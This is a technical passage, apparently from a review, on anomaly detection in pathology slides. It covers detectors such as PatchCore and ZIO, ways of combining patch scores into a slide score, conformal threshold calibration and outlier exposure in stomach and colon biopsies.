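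Even the best of these averages is low, and no detector scored highest on every dataset. The averages also overstate how well the detectors that need training would work in practice, because Cui and colleagues stopped training when the detectors did best on a validation set containing anomalies. A hospital looking for unknown diseases has no such set. When they used the final state of training instead, one distillation detector's average on the artificial patterns fell from 0.840 to 0.632. This choice doesn't affect PatchCore, which only stores features from a pretrained network.

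Patch size also made a large difference. On the colon biopsies, the average AUROC of all the detectors was 0.767 with patches of 1,812 × 1,812 pixels and 0.640 with patches of 512 × 512. On the mouse kidneys, the smaller patches did better, averaging 0.650 compared with 0.611 for the larger ones. The software shrank every patch to 256 × 256 pixels, so a large patch showed more of the tissue's arrangement but less of its detail.

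Cui and colleagues isolated this effect by drawing shapes on normal tissue. In one test, normal images contained small circles and abnormal ones contained small crosses. PatchCore separated them perfectly at full resolution, but its AUROC was 0.570 after the researchers shrank the images by a factor of eight. In another test, the images differed only in how many identical shapes they contained. On large patches, PatchCore's AUROC was 0.836 when normal images had many shapes and abnormal ones had few, but 0.516 when the researchers swapped the two.

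A nearest-neighbour detector could fail in the same way on inflamed tissue. Each inflammatory cell looks like cells in the normal pool, and only the number of inflammatory cells is unusual. A detector that compares small pieces of an image will find a match for every piece. The test with the shapes is weak evidence for this because it had only 16 normal and 16 abnormal images at the larger scale.

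In *Out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (2025), Pocevičiūtė, Ding, Bromée and Eilertsen asked whether foundation models make reconstruction detectors obsolete. Kahya and colleagues list the paper among early studies that tested detectors on easy cases, such as telling healthy colon from prostate cancer. They also cite it as showing that existing pathology detectors do not generalise well to slides from external cohorts. By that account, a feature detector that outperforms a reconstruction detector on one hospital's slides could still fail on another's.

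### Finding unknown lesions in mouse liver

Drug developers examine animal tissue for signs that a compound is toxic. They have many examples of healthy tissue and common lesions but few examples of rare lesions. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a system that names the common lesions and flags everything else as unknown.

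The researchers used 742 slides of mouse liver from 44 studies. A veterinary pathologist outlined areas of healthy tissue, eight common lesions such as necrosis and fibrosis, apoptosis (the death of single cells), and artefacts such as folds and blur. The researchers kept apoptosis and artefacts out of training. The test slides came from studies not used in training.

The system uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image model with 768-number embeddings, which Graf and colleagues adapted to liver by training a small set of added weights. A classifier first assigns each pixel to a known class. The detector then measures the Mahalanobis distance from the pixel's embedding, scaled to length 1, to the mean of that class only. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system changes the pixel's label to "unknown".

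Graf and colleagues gave each class its own threshold because some tissues were much rarer than others in their training data. About 74% of the annotated pixels were healthy, while microsteatosis, a build-up of tiny fat droplets, accounted for 0.09%. A single threshold set to accept 99% of all known pixels could still reject every pixel of microsteatosis. With separate thresholds, the detector has to accept the chosen share of each class. They set that share at 99.6%, which gave the fewest false alarms on the validation slides while keeping missed lesions below 0.25%.

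| Share of annotated pixels | One threshold | One threshold per class |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy tissue labelled as a lesion or unknown | 0.32% | 0.35% |
| Known lesions labelled unknown | 28.08% | 3.64% |
| Apoptosis and artefacts labelled healthy | 0.30% | 0.11% |
| Apoptosis and artefacts labelled as a known lesion | 0.69% | 10.51% |

The system's miss rate, the share of abnormal tissue it labels healthy, is 0.16% averaged over the known lesions and the held-out category. The false-alarm rate is 0.35%. Other scores that Graf and colleagues tried on the same features were much worse at finding unfamiliar tissue. With thresholds for each class, using the classifier's own confidence left 30% of the held-out pixels labelled healthy, and using a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around known data, left 24%.

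A miss rate of 0.16% suits toxicity screening, where a pathologist will look at any lesion whatever its label. The same system misses far more as a check on a diagnostic model, because giving an unfamiliar finding a known name, such as labeling apoptosis as necrosis, then counts as a miss. This happened to 10.5% of the held-out pixels. A single threshold cuts that share to 0.7%, but the system then marks 28% of known lesions as unknown, which would send many ordinary cases to the pathologist.

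The held-out test was also small, with 29 outlined areas of apoptosis and 49 of artefacts. Artefacts made up about 85% of the pixels, so the combined figures mostly reflect how well the system finds folds, blur and dirt, and are weaker evidence of how well it would find a rare disease.

The false-alarm rate per pixel does not determine how many slides will have false alarms. A rate of 0.35% on the roughly 299 million healthy test pixels means about a million wrongly flagged pixels, which could form a few large regions or be specks on every slide. When Graf and colleagues ran the system on six complete slides from untreated animals, most of the false alarms were at the edges of the tissue or smaller than a nucleus. They suggest excluding the edges and ignoring tiny regions, which should remove most of these.

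Some larger false alarms had a biological cause. Liver cells store glycogen, a form of sugar, and cells with little of it look denser and pinker. Most of the healthy training tissue was rich in glycogen, so the system marked part of the healthy, glycogen-poor tissue as unknown. Adding more glycogen-poor examples to the healthy training tissue might solve this, but all other normal variations would need examples too.

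For its best results, the system processes each area 36 times from slightly shifted positions and averages the outputs, which takes about 83 minutes per slide on one graphics processor. A single pass takes about 3 minutes, but it raises the overall miss rate from 0.16% to 0.38% and roughly doubles the share of held-out pixels labelled as a known lesion, to 20.6%.

### ZIO: a prototype from words and one slide

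Graf and colleagues needed thousands of outlined areas to describe their classes. Kahya and colleagues designed ZIO, their detector for whole slides, to work with one example slide per diagnosis. Its main version uses TITAN, which can embed both slides and text in the same space. It builds and uses its prototypes in four steps:

1. For each known cancer c, ZIO inserts several names for the cancer into sentence templates and averages the embeddings of the sentences. This gives a text prototype t_c.
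2. It embeds one slide of the cancer, which gives an image prototype v_c.
3. It averages the two with a weight of 0.5 each and scales the result to length 1: w_c = (0.5v_c + 0.5t_c) / ‖0.5v_c + 0.5t_c‖.
4. It measures the cosine similarity between a new slide z and each w_c, and keeps the highest. A low maximum marks the slide as unfamiliar.

Expanding the third step shows what the averaging does. Since v_c and t_c both have length 1,

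zᵀw_c = (zᵀv_c + zᵀt_c) / √(2 + 2v_cᵀt_c).

For each cancer, ZIO adds the slide's similarity to the picture and its similarity to the words, then divides the sum by a number fixed for that cancer. It chooses the cancer with the highest result only after doing this for every cancer. A slide therefore gets a high similarity only if the words and the picture both fit the same diagnosis.

The alternative is to choose the best match separately for words and pictures, then average the two results. A slide could then match adenocarcinoma in words and squamous cell carcinoma in appearance, and still pass. Kahya and colleagues compared the two approaches using seven rare brain tumours as the known classes and meningiomas, tumours of the brain's lining, as the unfamiliar ones. In a patch-based version of ZIO, the combined prototype had an AUROC of 0.887, against 0.828 for the average of separate scores.

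#### Results with lung cancer as the known task

Kahya and colleagues evaluated ZIO on more than 14,700 slides from five public collections. In the main test, the familiar slides were 803 slides of lung adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma from one collection, CPTAC. They repeated the test with 30 random choices of example slides and averaged the results. The table gives miss rates at a 5% false alarm rate. The slides with a different stain come from another collection, PLCO, and the rest come from CPTAC.

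| Unfamiliar slides | Words only | One slide per cancer | ZIO | ZIO using patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunohistochemistry stain | 0.0% | 16.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Glioblastoma | 13.7% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| Colon adenocarcinoma | 11.9% | 14.5% | 6.4% | 80.0% |
| Pancreatic adenocarcinoma | 46.4% | 26.2% | 18.9% | 15.8% |
| Breast cancer | 36.9% | 39.3% | 25.1% | 53.5% |
| Uterine cancer | 56.2% | 44.7% | 37.7% | 24.0% |

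ZIO catches most brain tumours and almost every slide with the wrong stain. But it misses more than a third of the uterine cancer slides (about 333 of 882) and raises roughly 40 false alarms on the familiar lung slides. Combining words with an example slide gave a lower miss rate for every cancer in the table than using either alone.

Ranking cancers as near or far does not predict these results well. Kahya and colleagues class colon adenocarcinoma as near to lung cancer and uterine cancer as far from it, yet ZIO's main version missed about six times as large a share of uterine slides as of colon slides. Like lung adenocarcinoma, most uterine cancers form glands, so the two may look more alike than the ranking implies.

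The patch version uses CONCH and scores a slide by the ten patches that best match each prototype. Its results vary widely between collections, even for the same organ. It missed 80% of colon cancers from CPTAC, 43% from TCGA and 19% from PLCO. The CPTAC figure may be high because slides from that collection share a style of preparation with the familiar lung slides, which would make them harder to tell apart. But shared preparation cannot explain all of the variation, because the method missed fewer pancreatic cancers in CPTAC (16%) than in TCGA (53%).

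All the familiar slides in this test came from one collection, CPTAC, so the 5% false-alarm rate applies to lung cancers from that collection. The test does not show how many lung cancers from other hospitals ZIO would flag. ZIO needs no training, but a hospital would still need a set of its own familiar slides to choose the threshold.

#### Rare cancers and misleading descriptions

A lung model is more likely to receive a rare lung cancer than a brain tumour. Kahya and colleagues tested how well ZIO detects rare lung cancers, using TCGA lung cancers as the familiar slides and 115 slides of rare types, including small-cell and large-cell carcinoma, as the unfamiliar ones. ZIO's AUROC was 0.870. It was about 0.97 for benign lung conditions, but those slides came from a different collection, GTEx, and differences in preparation could have made them easier to separate. Kahya and colleagues report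 only the AUROC for both tests, so the miss rate at 5% false alarms is unknown.

On rare brain tumours, with seven types as the known classes and 118 others as unfamiliar, ZIO missed 28% of slides and the patch version missed 71%. Kahya and colleagues suggest that single patches may lack the wider context that distinguishes such similar tumours. Giving ZIO ten example slides per class instead of one raised the AUROC only from 0.926 to 0.938.

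A detector that relies only on text descriptions can do much worse than chance. In another test, Kahya and colleagues treated immunohistochemistry slides as familiar and H&E slides of brain tumours as unfamiliar. The text prototypes had an AUROC of 0.147, which means that the brain tumour slides usually matched the description of the familiar slides better than the familiar slides did. Adding one example slide per class raised the AUROC to 0.996.

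ZIO's sentences describe only the known diagnoses. A developer could also write descriptions of abnormal tissue and flag any patch that matches them better than it matches descriptions of normal tissue. This should help with diseases that pathologists can name in advance, but it offers less protection against a finding nobody thought to describe.

### Were the 40 competing detectors tested fairly?

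Kahya and colleagues report that ZIO beat 40 other detectors, including nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores. All the detectors started from the same foundation-model embeddings, but ZIO's competitors did not score those embeddings directly.

For the competing detectors, Kahya and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on 1,293 CPTAC lung slides to separate adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma. They fed it each embedding as if it were an image one pixel high. The detectors then used this classifier's outputs or internal features. ResNet-18 detects patterns among neighbouring values, which suits pixels but not embeddings, because the order of the numbers in an embedding has no such meaning.

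Kahya and colleagues acknowledge that pathology researchers usually put a simpler classifier on top of slide embeddings. They chose ResNet-18 because most of the competing detectors were designed for such networks, and several need access to the network's internal layers. This justifies the choice for those detectors, but nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores need only a set of embeddings and could have used TITAN's directly.

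The extra step may have removed the information that these two scores rely on. Training rewards ResNet-18 only for separating two lung cancers. Features that distinguish lung from brain do not help with that task, so the network's internal description of a slide can lose them.

The results for the single-slide prototypes support this explanation. The prototypes use no text and only two example slides, one for each cancer, but they are compared with other slides in TITAN's own embedding space. The table again gives miss rates at 5% false alarms.

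| Unfamiliar slides | Nearest neighbours after ResNet-18 | Mahalanobis after ResNet-18 | One slide per cancer | ZIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunohistochemistry stain | 80.9% | 52.5% | 16.6% | 0.1% |
| Glioblastoma (CPTAC) | 88.6% | 33.3% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| Pancreatic cancer (CPTAC) | 80.8% | 51.1% | 26.2% | 18.9% |
| Breast cancer (TCGA) | 84.8% | 41.6% | 36.6% | 22.6% |

Using two example slides worked better than the classifier trained on 1,293 slides. When another trained network first combined the patch embeddings, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.549 on slides with a different stain, which is close to chance. The difference in stain is obvious to the eye, so this result suggests that the classifier had discarded it.

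The comparison shows that ZIO works better than adding a standard detector to this particular classifier, but not whether ZIO would beat a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score calculated on the original embeddings of all 1,293 slides. Testing this would be simple, though the Mahalanobis score would require estimating a 768-by-768 covariance matrix from fewer than two slides per dimension, and would probably need some correction for noise.

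Kahya and colleagues also overstate ZIO's margin on rare lung cancers. They say ZIO beat the competitors by 10–20% in the tests on other lung conditions, but the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.797 on the rare cancers, 7 points below ZIO. Some competitors trained with outlier exposure, which adds examples of unfamiliar slides to the training data. The basic version of outlier exposure reached only 0.694 on the rare cancers.

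### Scoring stability instead of distance

A detector can also make small changes to its input and measure how much the result changes. *StaDis* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) scores a slide's stability this way. Familiar slides should lie in regions where the model had plenty of training data, so a small change should have little effect. An unfamiliar slide may lie where the model is less stable, even if its distance from known tissue is not unusual.

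Kahya and colleagues write that StaDis, which scores whole slides, was tested on harder cases than earlier work, including different cancers of the same organ, but on only a few cancer types. They did not include StaDis among the 40 methods they compared with their own, so their results do not show whether stability or similarity to a prototype is the better score.

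## From patch scores to a flagged slide

ZIO's main version gives a whole slide one score, but most detectors score patches. At the patch size Kahya and colleagues use, 3.3 square centimetres of tissue yields about 5,000 patches, each with its own score. The laboratory needs a single decision on whether to flag the slide, so the software combines the patch scores into a slide score and compares it with a threshold.

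### Combining the patch scores

Sort a slide's n patch scores from highest to lowest, so that s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_n. Most rules average the first m of them:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_m) / m.

S is the maximum patch score when m = 1 and the mean of all patch scores in the slide when m = n. For values in between, developers set m to either a fixed share of the patches or a fixed number. Dippel and colleagues average the highest 10%. TRUECAM, a lung cancer system described in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), uses the 200 most extreme patches in a slide.

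Suppose a slide has 5,000 patches. A small lesion fills 20 of them, which score 0.95, and the others score 0.30. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the choice of m matters.

| Rule | Patches averaged | Score without the lesion | Score with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 0.300 | 0.950 |
| Mean of the top 10 | 10 | 0.300 | 0.950 |
| Mean of the top 1% | 50 | 0.300 | 0.560 |
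| Mean of the top 200 | 200 | 0.300 | 0.365 |
| Mean of the top 10% | 500 | 0.300 | 0.326 |
| Mean of all patches | 5,000 | 0.300 | 0.303 |

Under the top-10% rule, the lesion supplies only 20 of the 500 scores in the average, so the slide score is (20 × 0.95 + 480 × 0.30) / 500 = 0.326. This rise of 0.026 stands out if the scores of familiar slides typically vary by 0.005, but if they vary by 0.05, any threshold that avoids flagging ordinary slides will usually miss the lesion.

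The same lesion raises the score more in a smaller sample. The Munich slides of Dippel and colleagues average about 1,400 patches, so the top 10% is about 140 patches and the lesion would raise the score to 0.39. Their rule therefore suits small biopsies better than large surgical specimens.

The patch version of ZIO also averages a fixed number of patches, but it uses the ten that look most like a known cancer. Kahya and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 patches on rare brain tumours, and ten worked best. This rule checks whether the slide contains something familiar, so a slide with a typical lung adenocarcinoma and a separate, unfamiliar lesion would probably not be flagged.

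### Why the maximum raises so many false alarms

Real scores vary, and a few normal patches on most slides will score high by chance. The maximum looks ideal in the table because every normal patch there has the same score.

Suppose a rule flags a slide if the detector flags any of its 5,000 patches. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of normal patches and its errors are independent, a normal slide has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of passing. The rule would therefore raise a false alarm on about 99% of normal slides. Lowering that to 5% would require a detector that wrongly flags only about one normal patch in 97,000.

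With 500 patches per slide instead of 5,000, the same detector would flag 39% of normal slides. Any rule based on a fixed number of top patches is, to some degree, more likely to flag larger normal slides, because they have more chances to produce extreme scores. Averaging a fixed share of patches largely avoids this problem but weakens the signal from small lesions. A laboratory could also set separate thresholds for biopsies and surgical specimens.

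Another option is to count the anomalous patches. *Learning image representations for anomaly detection* (2022), a study of tissue changes in drug development, labels each patch normal or anomalous and uses the share of anomalous patches as the slide score. In the example, a normal slide would have five wrongly flagged patches on average, and only about 3% of normal slides would have ten or more. A laboratory that flagged slides at a threshold of ten patches would catch the 20-patch lesion and raise few false alarms, provided the errors were independent.

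### Errors in neighbouring patches

Errors on neighbouring patches are unlikely to be independent, because the patches usually show the same tissue. *Deep spatial context* (2024) tested whether nearby patches had similar values more often than chance would explain. They did in 99.4% of cases, where a case is one image analysed with one model and one definition of "nearby". With so many patches, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant, so this result shows that the dependence is common but not how strong it is.

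*Whole-Slide Image Analysis under Realistic Few-Shot Annotation Protocols* (2026) gives some idea of its strength. Adding a term that favours the same label for neighbouring patches raised a tissue classifier's balanced accuracy by 5.9 percentage points. Neither study measured an anomaly detector's errors, but a fold or an unusually thick area of tissue would affect adjacent patches similarly.

To see the effect on false alarms, suppose that normal patches fall into blocks, and that the detector flags either all the patches in a block or none of them. It still wrongly flags 0.1% of normal patches.

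| Patches in a block | Independent blocks on the slide | Normal slides with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 500 | 39.4% |
| 50 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

In every row, normal slides have an average of five wrongly flagged patches. When these errors are correlated, they fall on fewer slides, so fewer slides have a false alarm.

False alarms that occur in blocks also look more like disease. With blocks of 50, every slide that has any false alarm has at least 50 wrongly flagged patches, more than the 20 in the lesion. The counting rule then flags the same 9.5% of normal slides as the rule based on the maximum patch score. Since the size of real blocks is unknown and differs between slides, a laboratory cannot calculate the false-alarm rate for slides from the rate for patches and has to measure it on whole slides.

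### The maximum and the top 1% on the same slides

*Normal and Abnormal Pathology Knowledge-Augmented Vision-Language Model for Anomaly Detection* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two aggregation rules on lymph nodes. Its detector, Ano-NAViLa, combines CONCH's embedding of a patch with 92 terms for normal lymph-node tissue and 48 for abnormal tissue. The researchers trained a small network on normal patches from stomach lymph nodes, then tested it and seven other detectors on the Camelyon16 breast slides.

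The table gives AUROCs for four of the eight detectors. The last two columns leave out the slides whose metastases are all smaller than 2 millimetres.

| Detector | All metastases, maximum | All metastases, top 1% | Large metastases, maximum | Large metastases, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ano-NAViLa | 0.859 | 0.770 | 0.986 | 0.976 |
| CFA | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.757 | 0.770 |
| FastFlow | 0.699 | 0.734 | 0.724 | 0.771 |
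| AnoDDPM | 0.482 | 0.501 | 0.539 | 0.663 |

For Ano-NAViLa, the maximum was much better when the test included small metastases, but the two rules were almost equal on large ones. This fits the arithmetic above, since a small metastasis fills only part of the top 1% of patches. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test had only 49 metastatic slides.

Six of the seven competing detectors did slightly better with the top 1%. A likely reason is that they give high scores to more of the normal patches, so the highest score on a slide is often an error, and averaging reduces its effect. The best rule therefore depends on how well the detector scores individual patches, so a laboratory that changes its detector should test the rule again.

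Before applying either rule, Song and colleagues smoothed the map of patch scores with erosion. In its usual form, erosion replaces each score with the lowest score in the surrounding 3 × 3 patches. This removes isolated high scores and shrinks a lesion of 4 × 5 patches to 2 × 3. Their Camelyon16 patches were about 0.13 millimetres wide, so a metastasis narrower than about 0.4 millimetres could vanish. Removing the smoothing made little difference to Ano-NAViLa but affected most of the other detectors.

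### Setting the threshold from familiar slides

A laboratory can set the threshold without any anomalous slides. It collects familiar slides that the developers did not use for training, calculates a slide score for each, and uses a chosen percentile of those scores as the threshold. At the 95th percentile, 5% of these calibration slides score above the threshold, and about 5% of future familiar slides should too.

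Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a way to make "about 5%" precise. Suppose there are n calibration slides with scores S₁ to S_n, and a new slide scores S. With high scores marking anomalies, the slide's conformal p-value is

p = (1 + the number of calibration slides with S_i ≥ S) / (n + 1).

The laboratory flags the slide if p is no higher than its target false-alarm rate α. With 199 calibration slides and a 5% target, it flags a slide if nine or fewer calibration slides score at least as high, because (1 + 9) / 200 = 0.05.

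The false-alarm guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks:

1. Suppose the new slide is familiar and all n + 1 scores are different.
2. If the slides are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new slide has the same chance of every rank from 1 (the highest score) to n + 1.
3. A slide with rank r has r − 1 calibration slides above it, so its p-value is r / (n + 1).
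4. The laboratory flags it only if r ≤ α(n + 1). The probability of this is the number of whole ranks up to α(n + 1), divided by n + 1, which is never more than α.

In the example, the check flags a slide if it ranks among the ten highest out of 200, so the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they can only reduce false alarms. The argument works for any score and any aggregation rule, as long as the developers fix both before looking at the calibration slides.

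The number of calibration slides limits how strict the threshold can be. With n calibration slides, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), so a 1% target needs at least 99 slides. With fewer, the detector would never flag anything.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The argument covers only familiar slides, so the guarantee does not limit how many anomalous slides the detector misses. Even a detector that scored every slide at random would satisfy it. With a 5% false-alarm target, that detector would flag 5% of familiar slides and miss 95% of anomalous ones.

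The guarantee also depends on exchangeability. Independent slides from the same source meet this condition, but a laboratory can easily break it. If staff remove torn or faint slides from the calibration set, routine slides will tend to score higher and produce more false alarms than planned. A new scanner can have the same effect. Slides from one patient tend to have similar scores, so 200 slides from 50 patients contain less information than 200 from 200 patients. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses conformal p-values to select designs from generative models, mentions extensions for data whose distribution has shifted.

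Even when exchangeability holds, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a laboratory might have collected. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) calls such guarantees weak for this reason. A laboratory has only one calibration set, and if the slides in that set happen to score low, the threshold will be too low for as long as the laboratory uses it.

Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the resulting false-alarm rate. If scores vary continuously and slides are independent, it is a beta distribution:

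false-alarm rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down.

With 199 calibration slides and a 5% target, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 190) distribution. Its mean is 5%, but about one laboratory in ten would have a true rate above 7%. With 100 slides and a 10% target, the chance that the true rate exceeds 15% is about 5.5%. More slides help, but strict targets need a lot of them. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 calibration points and a 1% target, the true rate could still quite easily exceed 1.5%.

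A laboratory can allow for this by choosing a stricter cutoff. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for the p-value cutoff that keeps the false-alarm rate below a target with a chosen probability. With this method and the 199 slides, a laboratory that wants to be 90% sure of staying below 5% would flag only slides with p ≤ 0.03. Its false-alarm rate would then average 3%, but it would miss more anomalies.

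Developers might instead calculate a p-value for every patch and combine them, which would avoid having to choose an aggregation rule. Fisher's method does this by comparing −2 Σ log pᵢ with a chi-squared distribution. But it assumes the p-values are independent, and using the same calibration set for every patch makes them dependent. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many test points as calibration points, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 20.5% in large samples. This happens even if the patches are independent, so correlation between neighbours would add more error. Calibrating on scores for whole slides avoids both problems.

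### How many flags are real

The laboratory also needs to know how many of its flags point to real anomalies. This depends on the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and the prevalence, which is the share of incoming slides that are anomalous:

share of flags that are real = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)].

Suppose a laboratory processes 2,000 slides a month, 2% of them anomalous, and its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detector correctly flags 36 of the 40 anomalous slides and wrongly flags 98 of the other 1,960, so 36 of its 134 flags (27%) are correct.

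When anomalies are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct more than increasing sensitivity does. Perfect sensitivity would raise this share only to 29%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 42%. Prevalence matters as much. If 10% of the slides were anomalous, 67% of the flags would be correct with the same detector. Many test collections contain far more anomalies than routine work does, so the share of correct flags in a published test can be much higher than a hospital would see.

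The slides that pass also look reassuring, mostly because anomalies are rare. In the example, 4 of the 1,866 unflagged slides (0.2%) are anomalous, but only 2% of all slides were anomalous before the detector ran.

A laboratory can also try to control the share of flags that are false directly. Bates and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of a batch of m slides from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k slides. They prove that with conformal p-values this keeps the average share of false flags at or below α, if the familiar slides are independent of one another.

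This needs a large calibration set. With 199 calibration slides, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005. For a monthly batch of 2,000 slides, only 40 of them anomalous, and a target of 20% false flags, the procedure would have to flag at least 50 slides or none. With 1,999 calibration slides, it could flag as few as five.

### Zero misses among 100 slides

Developers can choose a threshold that catches every anomalous slide in a test collection, instead of one that limits false alarms. Dippel and colleagues did this with 100 anomalous stomach slides and 100 anomalous colon slides, and more than a third of all stomach cases were still classified as normal.

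A detector with 100% sensitivity on 100 anomalous slides may still miss anomalies on future slides. If the true miss rate is r and the threshold was fixed in advance, the probability of seeing no misses among 100 independent slides is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. This is 37% for a true miss rate of 1% and falls to 5% at a miss rate of 2.95%. The result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. The limit for zero misses among n slides is roughly 3/n, so showing that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 anomalies would take about 3,000 anomalous slides with no misses.

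Dippel and colleagues chose their threshold using the same anomalous slides they tested it on, which made zero misses certain. Even a detector that scored slides at random would have a sensitivity of 100% if its threshold were just below the lowest-scoring anomaly, although almost no familiar slides would pass. A new anomalous slide from the same population has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below all the other 100, so the expected miss rate is about 1%, not zero. The 3% limit still applies if the developers used those slides only to set the threshold. If they also used them to choose between models or aggregation rules, the true miss rate could be higher.

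The limit also applies only to the same mix of diseases. Catching all four metastatic melanomas in the stomach collection still allows for a miss rate of up to 53% for that disease. Many of the other diagnoses have just one slide, so their limit is 95%.

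## Rare disease in routine stomach and colon biopsies

Ten common findings, six in the stomach and four in the colon, account for about 90% of the cases in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*. The other 10% cover 56 diseases, including many cancers, and Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues wanted their detector to flag these cases. About half of the rare stomach diagnoses in their Berlin collection (17 of 33) have only one slide each.

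The journal version appeared in *NEJM AI* in October 2024. The researchers tested their detectors on the Berlin slides, then on slides from LMU, a university hospital in Munich.

| Slides | Berlin stomach | Berlin colon | Munich stomach | Munich colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common findings | 961 | 1,012 | 164 | 63 |
| Malignant tumours | 60 | 31 | 24 | 30 |
| Other growths | 22 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Inflammation | 12 | 52 | 2 | 55 |
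| Other rare findings | 6 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The stomach and colon collections hold 2,522 slides, of which 322 show a rare finding. The news article *AI Versus GI Disease* (Allerton, 2024) reports 5,423 slides of gastrointestinal biopsies, but that total includes 2,901 training slides that are mostly from other organs, such as the prostate, kidney and liver.

### Outlier exposure

Reconstruction and distance detectors learn only from normal tissue. Outlier exposure adds a second set of images, called auxiliary images, and trains a network to tell the two sets apart. The auxiliary images do not have to show the diseases the detector will later look for. The method comes from work on everyday photographs, where random pictures from the internet were useful outliers for almost any task.

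Dippel and colleagues trained one detector for the stomach and one for the colon. In each case, the network learned to separate patches of common findings from patches of other organs. It gives a patch x a raw output f(x), which a standard formula turns into a probability that the patch is "other":

p(x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−f(x))].

This probability is the anomaly score. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, averaged over a batch of B patches:

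L = −(1/B) × [Σ_common log(1 − p(x)) + Σ_auxiliary log p(x)].

The first sum runs over the common patches and the second over the auxiliary ones. A common patch adds 0.11 to the total before averaging if its score is 0.1, and 2.30 if its score is 0.9. For auxiliary patches, these two penalties are swapped.

Each batch had 16 common patches and 16 auxiliary ones. Half of the auxiliary patches came from "near" tissue and half from "far" tissue, meaning all other organs. Near tissue was colon and small intestine for the stomach detector, and stomach and small intestine for the colon detector. Near tissue makes the network learn fine differences, and far tissue exposes it to a wider range of patterns.

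Some tissue appears in nearly every organ. Stomach and prostate biopsies can both contain muscle and connective tissue, so the network would be trained on nearly identical patches with different labels, some "common" and some "other". It would then give ordinary muscle an intermediate score, which could cause false alarms. To avoid this, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between patches from the two sets and removed auxiliary patches that were too similar to the common ones.

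The stomach detector may have a related problem with intestinal metaplasia, a frequent change in long-standing gastritis in which the stomach lining comes to resemble the intestine. Because the detector is trained to class intestine as "other", it might flag this common change. Removing similar patches would help only if the common training slides contained enough metaplasia.

### Why it might catch diseases it never saw

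With equal numbers of common and auxiliary patches, the score that minimises the loss is

p(x) = q_auxiliary(x) / [q_auxiliary(x) + q_common(x)],

where each q is the probability density of such a patch in its set. A patch four times as likely among the auxiliary slides as among the common ones should score 0.8. The score is therefore a comparison of two likelihoods, like the optimal test that Järve and colleagues describe, but with tissue from other organs standing in for everything unfamiliar.

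The formula gives little information about the score of a melanoma in the stomach, because patches like it are very rare in both sets. That score depends on how the network generalises. It will be high if the features that distinguish stomach from liver or breast also distinguish stomach from melanoma, but the loss does not guarantee this.

BIFOLD's *AI in medicine*, a summary from the Berlin research institute involved in the study, describes the network as enclosing common findings within a "compact decision boundary". That is the aim, but this kind of classifier splits its feature space in two with a flat boundary, and an unfamiliar disease could fall on either side. The researchers also tried two losses that do enclose the common patches, by pulling them towards one point and pushing auxiliary patches away. The AUROCs hardly changed, so the flat boundary did no measurable harm, at least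 on the diseases in this collection.

The choice of auxiliary images mattered far more. The researchers tried several sets, using a single division into training and test slides.

| Auxiliary images | Colon slides, AUROC | Stomach slides, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.522 | 0.752 |
| Public slides of seven cancers (TCGA) | 0.827 | 0.888 |
| Berlin kidney | 0.868 | 0.883 |
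| Berlin breast | 0.890 | 0.899 |
| Berlin small intestine | 0.917 | 0.924 |
| All 2,901 auxiliary Berlin slides | 0.885 | 0.935 |
| The same slides plus stomach or colon | 0.915 | 0.944 |

Photographs failed because the network could separate them from tissue slides almost immediately, without learning anything about stomachs or colons. The TCGA slides come from other laboratories, so the network could similarly rely on differences in stain and preparation instead of learning about the tissue. These slides also showed mostly cancers, with less variety of tissue.

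Dippel and colleagues conclude that outliers should be both varied and similar to the normal tissue. In the colon, similarity mattered most. Small intestine alone matched the full set, and using all 2,901 slides without stomach was worse. In the stomach, the full set was about two points better than small intestine alone. A laboratory copying the method should therefore collect outliers from neighbouring organs first, and take them from its own archive so that the network cannot rely on the stain.

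The method needs fewer common slides than the size of the collection suggests. When the researchers varied the number of common slides from 1 to about 1,000, the AUROC levelled off at about 100 slides. A network trained from scratch also performed about as well as one that started from CTransPath, a pathology model pretrained on public slides. CTransPath's pretraining images include many cancers, although without their diagnoses. The network trained from scratch did not learn from those images, so its performance supports the claim that the detector needs examples of common disease only.

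### Results on the Berlin slides

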